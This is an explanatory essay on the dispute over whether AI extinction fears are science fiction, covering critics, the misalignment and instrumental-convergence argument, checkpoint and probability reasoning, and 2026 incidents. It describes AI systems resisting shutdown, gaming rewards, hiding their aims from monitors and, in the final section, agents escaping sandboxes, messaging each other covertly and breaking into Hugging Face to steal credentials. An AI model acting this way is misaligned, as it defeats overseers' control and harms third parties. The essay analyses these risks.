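# The criticism that AI safety concerns are science fiction, and the case for worrying about infrastructure and social harms instead

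## What are the critics and the safety researchers arguing about?

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Some of them think a future system could escape human control and kill everyone. Critics call this science fiction and say governments should spend their time on dangers that are already here or close at hand. These include software that sends police to the wrong person's door or cuts off a family's benefits by mistake. The critics also worry about critical infrastructure, which means power grids, payment networks, hospitals and other systems whose failure disrupts a whole society. Much of this infrastructure runs on fragile computers.

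The dispute is more than ten years old. It reached front pages in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, and wrote that people in his field believed their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "AI risk" and "that's science fiction" can each mean several things.

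### What safety researchers are afraid of

People in the field usually worry about accidents, misuse and loss of control.

An accident is damage that nobody intended, often because a system did what its makers told it to do rather than what they wanted. Researchers use the term "misalignment" for a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want, and small cases of it are common. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a program trained to play a racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go with winning, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of heading for the finish. The same kind of mistake in a hospital could hurt people without any machine rebelling.

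People could cause a catastrophe by misusing an AI that does what it is told. Mark O'Connell, a writer who does not believe the extinction story, counts attempts to make biological weapons with Claude among the real threats in his column for The Irish Times. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, described another case in a 2023 interview, published by Briefly as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. He said someone could use AI to manipulate the markets, and the victims could wrongly blame Russia and end up in a nuclear war with it.

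Only loss of control involves a rogue AI, a system that pursues aims its operators did not intend and resists or evades correction. The usual argument starts from superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines, roughly, as a computer system far better than humans at nearly every mental task. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system that is good at AI research builds a better one, which does the same, faster than people can follow. The computer scientist I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965.

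Almost any goal given to such a system would be easier to reach with more resources, and very hard to reach once somebody had switched the system off. A capable planner would therefore gather resources and guard against shutdown. Bostrom's illustration is a machine whose only instruction is to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else, and when people try to stop it, it treats them as an obstacle. He made the example absurd to show that a harmless instruction could end this way.

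That chain doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, although many critics attack those ideas. Brookings regards AI models as tools with no purposes of their own, yet still concludes that building a superintelligent one would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on misalignment. The steps open to doubt are whether anyone can build such a system, whether it would form those intermediate goals, and whether it could win. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, is mainly a worry about this last kind of failure, though a person might also cause such a catastrophe with an engineered disease.

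### From Bostrom's book to Coxon's resignation

Bostrom set out the argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014. The same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, while the long-term effects depend on whether anyone can control it. For years afterwards, the idea stayed mostly among researchers and a small circle of enthusiasts.

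ChatGPT brought concerns about AI safety to a wider audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. The same month, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

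At the Paris summit in February 2025, policymakers shifted their focus away from existential risk. Brookings approved, arguing that AI firms were "not very close" to building anything that could threaten humanity.

Warnings from inside the companies continued. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. By then, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a test environment and broken into an outside company.

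Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had spent about three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He did most of that work at OpenAI and the last four months of it at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his forecast of systems that "can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". He denied that this was marketing, and said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reports, in Croatian, the hopeful part of the thread, where he said the July break-in had made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. He still did not think anyone was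 on track to prevent a global race.

The post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million and Sharma's about one million. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. O'Connell and Arc Digital both attributed that estimate to Coxon, but *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post in which Hubinger gave it.

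Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, considers why this warning drew more attention than earlier ones. He doubts that the argument was any different and points to a change in the public mood. By September, polls showed that at least seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near them, and similar numbers worried about electricity bills, so people were already angry with AI companies when the warning came. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, so 115 million views are not evidence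 for or against Coxon's claims.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested. Fortune (2026) gave him credit for that but complained that he had a call to action for fellow researchers and none for the public. He had kept his shares in OpenAI, however, and NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that at Stanford in November he called them "blood money", declined to give them up, and said he was not sure that resigning had been right. After some days of ridicule, he promised to donate their whole value to AI safety organisations. By then he also had an answer to Fortune's complaint. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he told AFP outside Anthropic's offices, after the company's record stock-market listing, that only political action would slow the companies down. Coxon's conduct has no bearing on whether a superintelligent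 system would be dangerous, but it does affect how far to trust him as a witness to what his colleagues think, though Hubinger's support counts for more there than Coxon's finances.

### Five claims inside one complaint

The complaint that AI safety concerns are science fiction usually combines several claims, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

The most literal criticism is that the scenarios come from stories. Philip Ball, a British science writer, traces them in Prospect from *Frankenstein* (1818) through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers wipe out humanity, to Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He thinks the industry has exploited this tradition, so that audiences gasp when they should ask questions. Coxon did not help his side's case when he called the technology "basically out of science fiction" in a Fox News interview that The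 Daily Wire reproduced. But novelists described trips to the Moon long before engineers sent people there, so a scenario's origin in fiction doesn't show that it can't happen.

Marcus argues well on the separate question of whether the scenarios are improbable. He supposes for the sake of argument that machines are superintelligent and want to take over, then asks how that would lead to the death of every human. He says he has never seen a careful answer. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he finds its account of the extinction itself weak.

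Other sceptics doubt that AI will get that far. Brookings cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, a system that matches people in all areas. Brookings also wrote in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. By November 2026, NDTV reported, some in the industry thought self-improving AI had already arrived, and others thought it was about a year away. People in the industry may be wrong about their own products, but the confident dismissal of 2025 no longer describes the debate.

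Another complaint is that extinction dominates the debate. An editorial in the journal *Nature* said so in 2023, and Salon makes the same complaint in relation to climate change. This is a claim about attention, which one could in principle measure in headlines, research money or laws. September 2026 fits the complaint very well, but the Paris summit does not.

A fourth claim is that social harm and infrastructure failure are the realistic dangers. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), the journalist Branko Marcetic writes that the havoc is already visible. He argues that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready, and that people unfamiliar with it accept its output even when it is wrong. Ball's list of harms includes junk content, the theft of intellectual property, lost jobs and the power of the companies.

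On infrastructure, the computer scientist Cal Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and in October 2026 Marcus ran a headline about AI agents hitting American banks and wondered what would come next. The TechCentral.ie column *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* finds no convincing evidence for a murderous superintelligence but takes seriously the fear that AI may soon break the encryption that banks and governments rely on. Critics tend to group these infrastructure risks with harms such as wrongful arrests and call them all "real". Wrongful arrests have already happened, while an AI-driven collapse of the banking system is still a forecast, though it requires far fewer steps than the paper-clip machine scenario.

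The distraction argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, told *Wired* that the "machine-god narrative" is "meant to distract us" from autonomous weapons, climate damage and bosses who use AI as an excuse to sack people. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in *Prospect* that building regulation around a fantasy means losing sight of "where the real power lies". His claim is milder because it does not allege that anyone intends the distraction. Both claims are about cause, so heavy coverage of extinction is not enough to prove them without evidence that the attention would otherwise have gone to present harms such as wrongful arrests and weak power grids.

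### The critics are not one camp

Gebru belongs to a group of AI ethics scholars that includes the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who showed that commercial face-analysis software performed badly on darker-skinned women. They first ask who gets hurt and who holds power. Bender does not accept that "AI" names a coherent set of technologies. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab quotes her as saying that companies use the term to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

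Technical sceptics such as Marcus, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell start instead with what AI systems cannot do. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote with Jacob Browning in 2023 that a system trained on language alone would never approach human intelligence. He was recommending a different way to reach it, which Bender would be unlikely to do. Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come eventually.

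Engineers of safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls or railway signals, think about risk differently. They ask how often a part fails, what fails with it, and whether an operator has time to step in. They pay little attention to a machine's motives, so they are impatient with stories about robot uprisings. They are equally impatient with anyone who wants to put a chatbot of unknown reliability in a control room.

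Politicians and executives who oppose regulation use much of the same language for the opposite purpose. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen complained of "hysterical fear and paranoia" on the site of his firm, a16z. His examples of the panic include extinction, lost jobs, crippling inequality and bad people doing awful things, so he dismisses both Gebru's fears and Bostrom's. President Trump has called the AI apocalypse a "hoax". This fits poorly with Arc Digital's version of the distraction argument, which holds that apocalyptic fantasies are useful to people who oppose regulation, since two of the most prominent such people reject those fantasies. O'Connell partly answers this objection by arguing that when the companies themselves ask for guardrails, they mean self-regulation.

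Sceptics are not generally against rules either. Marcus sat beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at a Senate hearing in May 2023 and argued for a national or international agency to govern AI, TerraDaily reported. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article whose writers call themselves friends of technological progress, also argues that governments should deal with the real risks, since software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage. The "p(doom)" in its title is slang for one's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

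The critics differ most sharply over whether the people issuing the warnings mean them. O'Connell thinks talk of apocalypse helps attract investment, because a product that could end the world seems very valuable. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and in Prospect he calls Coxon a junior researcher. Marcus finds it absurd to call Coxon entry-level, given his years at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, faults Coxon for exaggerating the timing and saying too little about current harms, but finds his account of how the laboratories think plausible. Marcus believes the fear is sincere but still faults it, because he thinks each new warning brings the companies more money. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI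 Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks the use of made-up probabilities, but also scolds critics on the left for dismissing the warning by reflex.

Newport regards superintelligence as a fairy tale, but the more he talks to people connected with the AI companies, the more he thinks that faith in it drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. If he is right, the idea can do harm even if it is false, because it gives believers a reason to excuse negligence today.

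## Is the rogue-machine scenario science fiction?

Philip Ball is right that people told stories about manufactured beings turning on their makers long before anyone built a computer. The line from *Frankenstein* through *R.U.R.* to the *Terminator* films is easy to trace. But critics usually go further, claiming that these stories shape what researchers and reporters find plausible, and that governments end up making policy about fictional scenarios as a result.

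In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues strongly that the rogue-machine scenario is science fiction. The sources he names include Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the runaway computer networks in William Gibson's novels, and HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He writes that what used to be a thought experiment in a story now serves as a "quasi-political forecast". He puts much of the blame on Bostrom, who he says made speculation look like science by sorting the routes to superintelligence and the ways it could go wrong into neat categories. He concedes that this abstract work clarified questions about control, which later helped more practical discussions of safety.

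In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) describes how science fiction and scientific research influence each other. Novelists borrow ideas from laboratories, and writers such as Arthur C. Clarke and Ursula K. Le Guin have inspired several generations of scientists and engineers. Some colleges use science fiction to teach computer science. Grba worries that an attractive story can fix an idea in engineers' minds, whether or not the idea is sound, and leave less room for alternatives.

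However, his own history of the runaway machine is more mixed than the charge suggests. He traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, and then to I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The clear link to fiction is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction novelist. In the 1980s and 1990s, Vinge helped turn Good's idea into the "singularity", a point at which technical progress becomes so fast that it changes human life irreversibly. At least one influential person therefore worked in both computer science and science fiction, but Good had set out the central argument by 1965.

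The evidence that films affect what people believe about AI is weaker than critics tend to suggest. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 about the stories that dominate public discussion of AI. The scholars mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and technology companies for exaggerating both the hopes and the fears. One wondered how people would feel if their first AI story had been *WALL-E*, a film about a robot that tidies up after humans. Another said that people in Japan do not share the Western fear of robots. These are informed opinions, but the study did not measure what audiences believed before and after watching a film. The interviews also took place more than two years before ChatGPT, when one scientist could dismiss the idea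 that any AI system did anything like what most humans can do.

### What 81 academic papers assume

In the journal *AI and Ethics*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on AI as an existential risk. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrolled AI. They found 233 items, 45 of which were duplicates. They read the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110, then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria on closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

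Many of the papers did not impress them. A large share invoked consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling when describing AI out of control, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Papers also tended to move from present-day AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without defining AGI or showing how it could be built. Almost none discussed the chips, electricity, investment and politics that any future AI would depend on.

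Bareis and colleagues were also suspicious of the forecasts in the papers they reviewed. Several papers cited a survey in which experts, on average, gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2061. One author put the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 per cent. Two others thought that agents built on language models could reduce the likelihood of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesswork look objective and make authors look like experts on the future. They conclude that the scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to priorities for policymakers.

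This is decent evidence that much of the peer-reviewed literature is weak, but it is less good evidence about the danger itself. The reviewers judged plausibility by reading and discussing the articles, and they mostly report their findings in words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion" where counts would have been more helpful. They looked for peer-reviewed articles, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so they may well have missed the best and worst versions of the argument. A paper that assumes conscious machines without defending the assumption is a poor paper, but the safety researchers' main argument does not require consciousness.

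The critics' side has a similar weakness. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found plenty of interviews and opinion pieces dismissing the risk but hardly any scholarly work that laid out the argument premise by premise, so they tried to do it themselves. They are mostly philosophers, and one works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they are not neutral. Their reconstructions are still useful because readers can check each premise for themselves.

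### What a fictional ancestor proves

If every worried researcher had got the fear from *The Terminator*, that would be a good reason to discount their agreement, because hundreds of signatures on a statement mean less when the signatories all got the idea from the same place. It still wouldn't show whether a machine could escape control, which depends on machines and the people who run them. The science fiction charge can therefore weaken an appeal to authority, but it does very little to rebut an argument whose steps can be inspected.

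A vivid story feels more likely than it is, which is a problem for safety researchers. Each extra detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less probable, since every detail has to come true. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay from the days of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI system emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture becomes a microscopic factory that makes artificial bacteria, which spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky meant this as a modest example of what a superintelligence could do. Some readers give up on the whole argument because the story seems absurd to them, and others are so gripped by it that they forget how many steps have to work.

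The blogger behind Nintil thinks a rogue machine would be dangerous even if advanced nanotechnology were impossible, the machine could not improve itself very much, and it manipulated people no better than the best human con artist. It would still have great speed, a perfect memory and superior planning, in a world where strangers can rent computing power and impersonate each other online. He also points out that many ordinary inventions were once science fiction, by which he means future inventions whose details nobody can yet work out.

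His exercise covers only part of the question. He assumed that somebody builds the system, that safety research fails and that the system has a destructive goal, and then asked how much damage it could do. He also thought the models of his day were probably safe to make larger, which shows that people can take this danger seriously without fearing every new chatbot.

### The argument step by step

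Swoboda and colleagues give a fuller version of the reasoning behind the paper-clip machine. It starts with the difficulty of saying what we want. Stuart Russell illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. Engineers face the same difficulty when they give a system a target that stands in for what they care about. One of the scientists whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed read *2001* in this way. HAL put the outcome of the mission above the lives of the crew, which the scientist called "an error of specification from a software standpoint". This reading explains HAL's behaviour without assuming that it hates anyone.

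Melanie Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values, such as the rule against killing everybody. An AI that learns from an enormous amount of human writing does pick up a good deal about what people mean. But it could understand what people want without pursuing it, as a con artist does with his victims.

The next step in the argument is what safety researchers call instrumental convergence. A final goal is what a system is ultimately trying to achieve, and an instrumental goal is something useful on the way there. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. For example, a system whose task is to cut a factory's energy bill cannot do so after somebody has deleted it. It could do the task better with more computing power and greater intelligence, and it would stop if somebody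 gave it a different goal. So it has a reason to preserve itself, acquire resources, improve its own abilities and protect its goal from changes.

Grba objects that there is no reason to think software built for one purpose would invent the concept of domination and adopt it as its ultimate aim. That is a fair reply to many films, but in this argument the machine seeks power only as a means to another goal. A better objection is that a system does not necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. A chess program would win more games if nobody could switch it off, but it has no representation of the switch. To seek power as a means, a system must plan over long periods and take its own operators into account. The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence of how far today's AI agents do this.

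The next step in the argument is that recursive self-improvement could make a system more capable than humans before anyone has worked out how to supervise it. El Louadi (2025), a management scholar in Tunis, criticizes this step most strongly in his manuscript *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He found no case of sustained self-improvement in the 60 years since Good described it, and noted that human researchers had come up with every major advance in AI model design between 2023 and 2025. He also noted that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025.

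The MMLU comparison proves much less than he thinks. Nobody can score more than 100 on the test, so yearly gains have to shrink as models approach the top. His point about who had the ideas is stronger, but he was writing in November 2025, and people in the industry have since begun to argue over whether self-improving AI has already arrived. Bareis and colleagues highlight a more durable objection from the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth in AI will run into physical limits, such as the difficulty of making transistors ever smaller, and that research is becoming less productive. Growth surely cannot go on for ever, but the safety researchers' argument only requires it to continue until machines can outwit their supervisors. Thorstad would have to show that the limits come before that point.

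Slow growth would give people longer to find mistakes, but they would still have to find them and be able to correct them. Sooner or later the operators discover that the system is not doing what they meant, so they try to change its goal or turn it off. A system that plans will treat this as one more obstacle to its goal. If it is also far better than people at strategy, persuasion and finding weaknesses in software, it will probably have prepared for the attempt. Swoboda and colleagues say people would then find it virtually impossible to regain control.

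Even if people lost control of a machine, that would not necessarily lead to the death of every human. Gary Marcus has complained about the gap between these two outcomes, and several AI researchers have focused their criticism on it.

### Who would keep the lights on?

In 2023, four AI researchers, one of them at Google, granted for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible and asked how it would kill us (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*). One species can drive another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it or ruining its environment. The researchers argued that AI as it exists does none of these things to people.

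Their best point is that an AI system depends on people for its resources. People generate its electricity, make its chips, mine and ship the metals that chip factories need, build the data centres and lay the internet cables. A machine that killed us would soon stop working unless robots had already taken over all of these jobs, and robotics advances much more slowly than software. Richards and colleagues think a superintelligence would recognise this and look after us, because it would need us as much as we need oxygen-producing plants. Every large move towards a fully automated economy would give people another chance to see what was happening and step in.

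They apply the same reasoning to weapons. A machine could kill enormous numbers of people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that it could control, which would be reckless even if the machine were stupid. They also consider whether a superintelligence could talk people into building its power stations, and propose countering manipulation with training and software, much as organisations already do with phishing emails.

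The dependence on human labour is a serious problem for the scenario in which a machine kills everybody soon after it surpasses us. It is less of a problem if the machine plans years ahead. Such a machine has a reason to keep people alive and working until it can do without them, but it may have no reason to leave them in charge. The checkpoints may also be hard to recognise at the time, because the people who automate a port or a mine will correctly see it as a way to cut costs.

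Swoboda and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a formal argument with three premises:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints people decide, among other things, whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
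3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

It follows that people can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions along the way. The psychologist Steven Pinker's shorter version is that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn off the computers. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, though mainly because people could misuse it.

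In their reply, Swoboda and colleagues separate the decision to build a superintelligence from everything that comes after. They think the checkpoints are nearly worthless once it exists. It could make money on the financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and store copies of itself in many places. It could also become so embedded in power grids and payment networks that switching it off would do terrible damage. They have more hope of stopping it at the decision to build, but that requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate in not building it. New models have shown abilities that even their developers did not predict, and the tools for looking inside them can produce plausible but wrong explanations. As for cooperation, no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

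Half of this reply is true more or less by definition. If a superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything, it also outperforms them at getting past checkpoints. How much intelligence can overcome a shortage of chips or electricity is still an open question. The blog Nintil observes that a superintelligent data centre in the middle of the Amazonian jungle could do nothing of interest, and that people who assume a machine will always find a way tend not to study how to stop it.

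The argument about the decision to build is better, because it rests on how companies behave. However, a single failed pause in 2023 is weak evidence, and even Jacob Coxon thought the July 2026 break-in had made a slower pace easier to agree on. The formal conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because people can fail to prevent something even when they are able to.

### Capability without power

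Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more developed case that people will stay in control. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. They expect it to change the world, but over decades.

They reach this view by separating the invention of AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to use them. In an earlier study, they collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, in part because complicated models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, a tool from the health software company Epic, meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening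 reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. This was partly because it had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

People adopt new technology slowly even where nobody's life is at stake. Factories took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now two years old, and the historical examples are better evidence that adoption is slow.

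Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will go on becoming more capable, but deny that this must make it more powerful, meaning more able to change the world around it. Many safety researchers assume that a capable enough system will acquire power, and try to make sure it has the right goals when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use established engineering methods to keep it from getting that power, with several layers of safeguards so that no single one has to be perfect. They would give a system access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible where possible, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. People could audit the system before use and monitor it afterwards, with help from simpler and more reliable AI systems.

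They also think nobody would trust the paper-clip machine with important work, because an AI system has to prove itself on small tasks first. If a robot sent to a shop to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the clips, the company would shut it down and redesign it. For this reason they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, comparing it to an asteroid. In early 2025 astronomers gave one asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. The danger from misalignment may likewise turn out to be zero, and research could tell us. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because we can't find out now how future leaders will behave.

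The trial period is good at catching machines that misbehave openly, but it is likely to miss one that behaves well until it has enough power, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it a "mere engineering problem" and expect better AI to help people detect it, especially as developers can look inside a model. They may be right, but engineers made aeroplanes safer by studying a great many crashes, and AI developers may not get as many chances to learn from a machine that seeks power.

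The history of regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe raises another difficulty for their argument. Unsafe self-driving car companies lost business because everyone could see the accidents. Social media companies did not lose business in the same way for their mistakes, because it is hard to show that a recommendation system caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and they leave out military AI.

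Slow adoption protects people only from harm that depends on adoption. The OpenAI agents that broke into an outside company in July 2026 came from a test environment, so no hospital or bank had to install them first. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider an agent that escapes and copies itself. They would rely on the same external defences that protect against human criminals, such as better cybersecurity and sturdier infrastructure, which is one reason they favour a policy of resilience. Their optimism therefore depends a good deal on how good those defences are.

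To their credit, Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions that could prove them wrong. They do not expect AI to do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They say that persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity is a poor test of dangerous persuasion, because people often give to charity anyway. If machines turn out to be far better than people at harmful persuasion, control will be harder than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

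### Multiplying the steps

A common sceptical move is to point out that the catastrophe needs several things to happen, and that multiplying uncertain steps gives a small number. Take four of them. Somebody builds a system that plans far better than people do. It pursues something its makers did not intend. They fail to correct it. It then kills everyone or takes control for good. Suppose each step has a 50 per cent chance, given that the ones before it have happened:

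0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25 per cent

If each of the four steps has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the whole story has only about a 6 per cent chance, so a story can be unlikely even when every step is plausible. But the 50 per cent figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. At 80 per cent a step the result is 41 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is 0.16 per cent, so a fourfold disagreement about each step becomes a 256-fold disagreement about the whole story. A sceptic can also lower the result by dividing the story into more steps, since eight steps at 50 per cent give only 0.4 per cent. This is legitimate only if the added steps are still uncertain once the earlier ones have happened.

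The phrase "given that the ones before it have happened" matters a great deal. People often estimate each step on its own and multiply the results, which is correct only if the steps have nothing to do with one another. Here they probably do. Imagine that the great unknown is how good machines can become at long-term planning, and that there is an even chance of "very good" and "not very". If they become very good, each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance. If not, each has a 10 per cent chance. Anyone asked about a single step would still say 50 per cent, but the chance of all four is now

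0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33, or 33 per cent

That is about five times the original answer, because the same unknown fact affects every step. If one step goes badly, the others probably will too.

The connection can also work in the other direction, because people may become more careful if an early system misbehaves in public. If this cuts the probability of each of the last two steps to 25 per cent, the total falls to about 1.6 per cent. Richards and colleagues are in effect betting that trouble at one step will make people more alert at the next.

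A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. A system might do its damage by hacking, spreading an engineered disease or gradually taking over the economy. If three independent routes each had a 6.25 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9375³, or about 17.6 per cent. The routes are unlikely to be fully independent, since all of them need somebody to build the system. If they share only that first step, the chance drops to 16.5 per cent.

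None of these results estimates the real danger. Bareis and colleagues are right that a number can make a guess look like a measurement, and Narayanan and Kapoor decline to put probabilities on their own forecast. The calculations are more useful for thinking about defences. Five checkpoints that each miss half of all dangerous systems would together miss about 3 per cent if they fail independently. But if all five depend on people noticing that a machine is hiding its aims, a machine that hides them well may get past every one. A sixth checkpoint of the same kind would add little protection, and less than a cut-off that works whether or not anyone understands the machine.

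## Did the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 make the fear real?

Before 2026, examples of AI systems pursuing something their makers had not intended came mostly from racing games and laboratory demonstrations. Between April and July 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computers belonging to several companies and an Australian government agency, though their operators had not meant them to attack any of these targets. The known damage was small, but the agents left long records, so the two sides can now argue about actual break-ins.

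### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident began when OpenAI tested how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release. OpenAI set thousands of copies to work on hacking exercises called ExploitGym, with some of the usual safeguards off so that it could see the models' full abilities. Each copy had to obtain a secret code, known as a flag, by using one particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant the copies to work alone in sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments with no route to the internet.

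Some of the agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service, and then found a way to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

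OpenAI says in its own technical report, also from August, that the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They collected passwords and keys, copied four private collections of code, and gained administrator access to part of the company's computing system. Most of this happened between 11 and 13 July.

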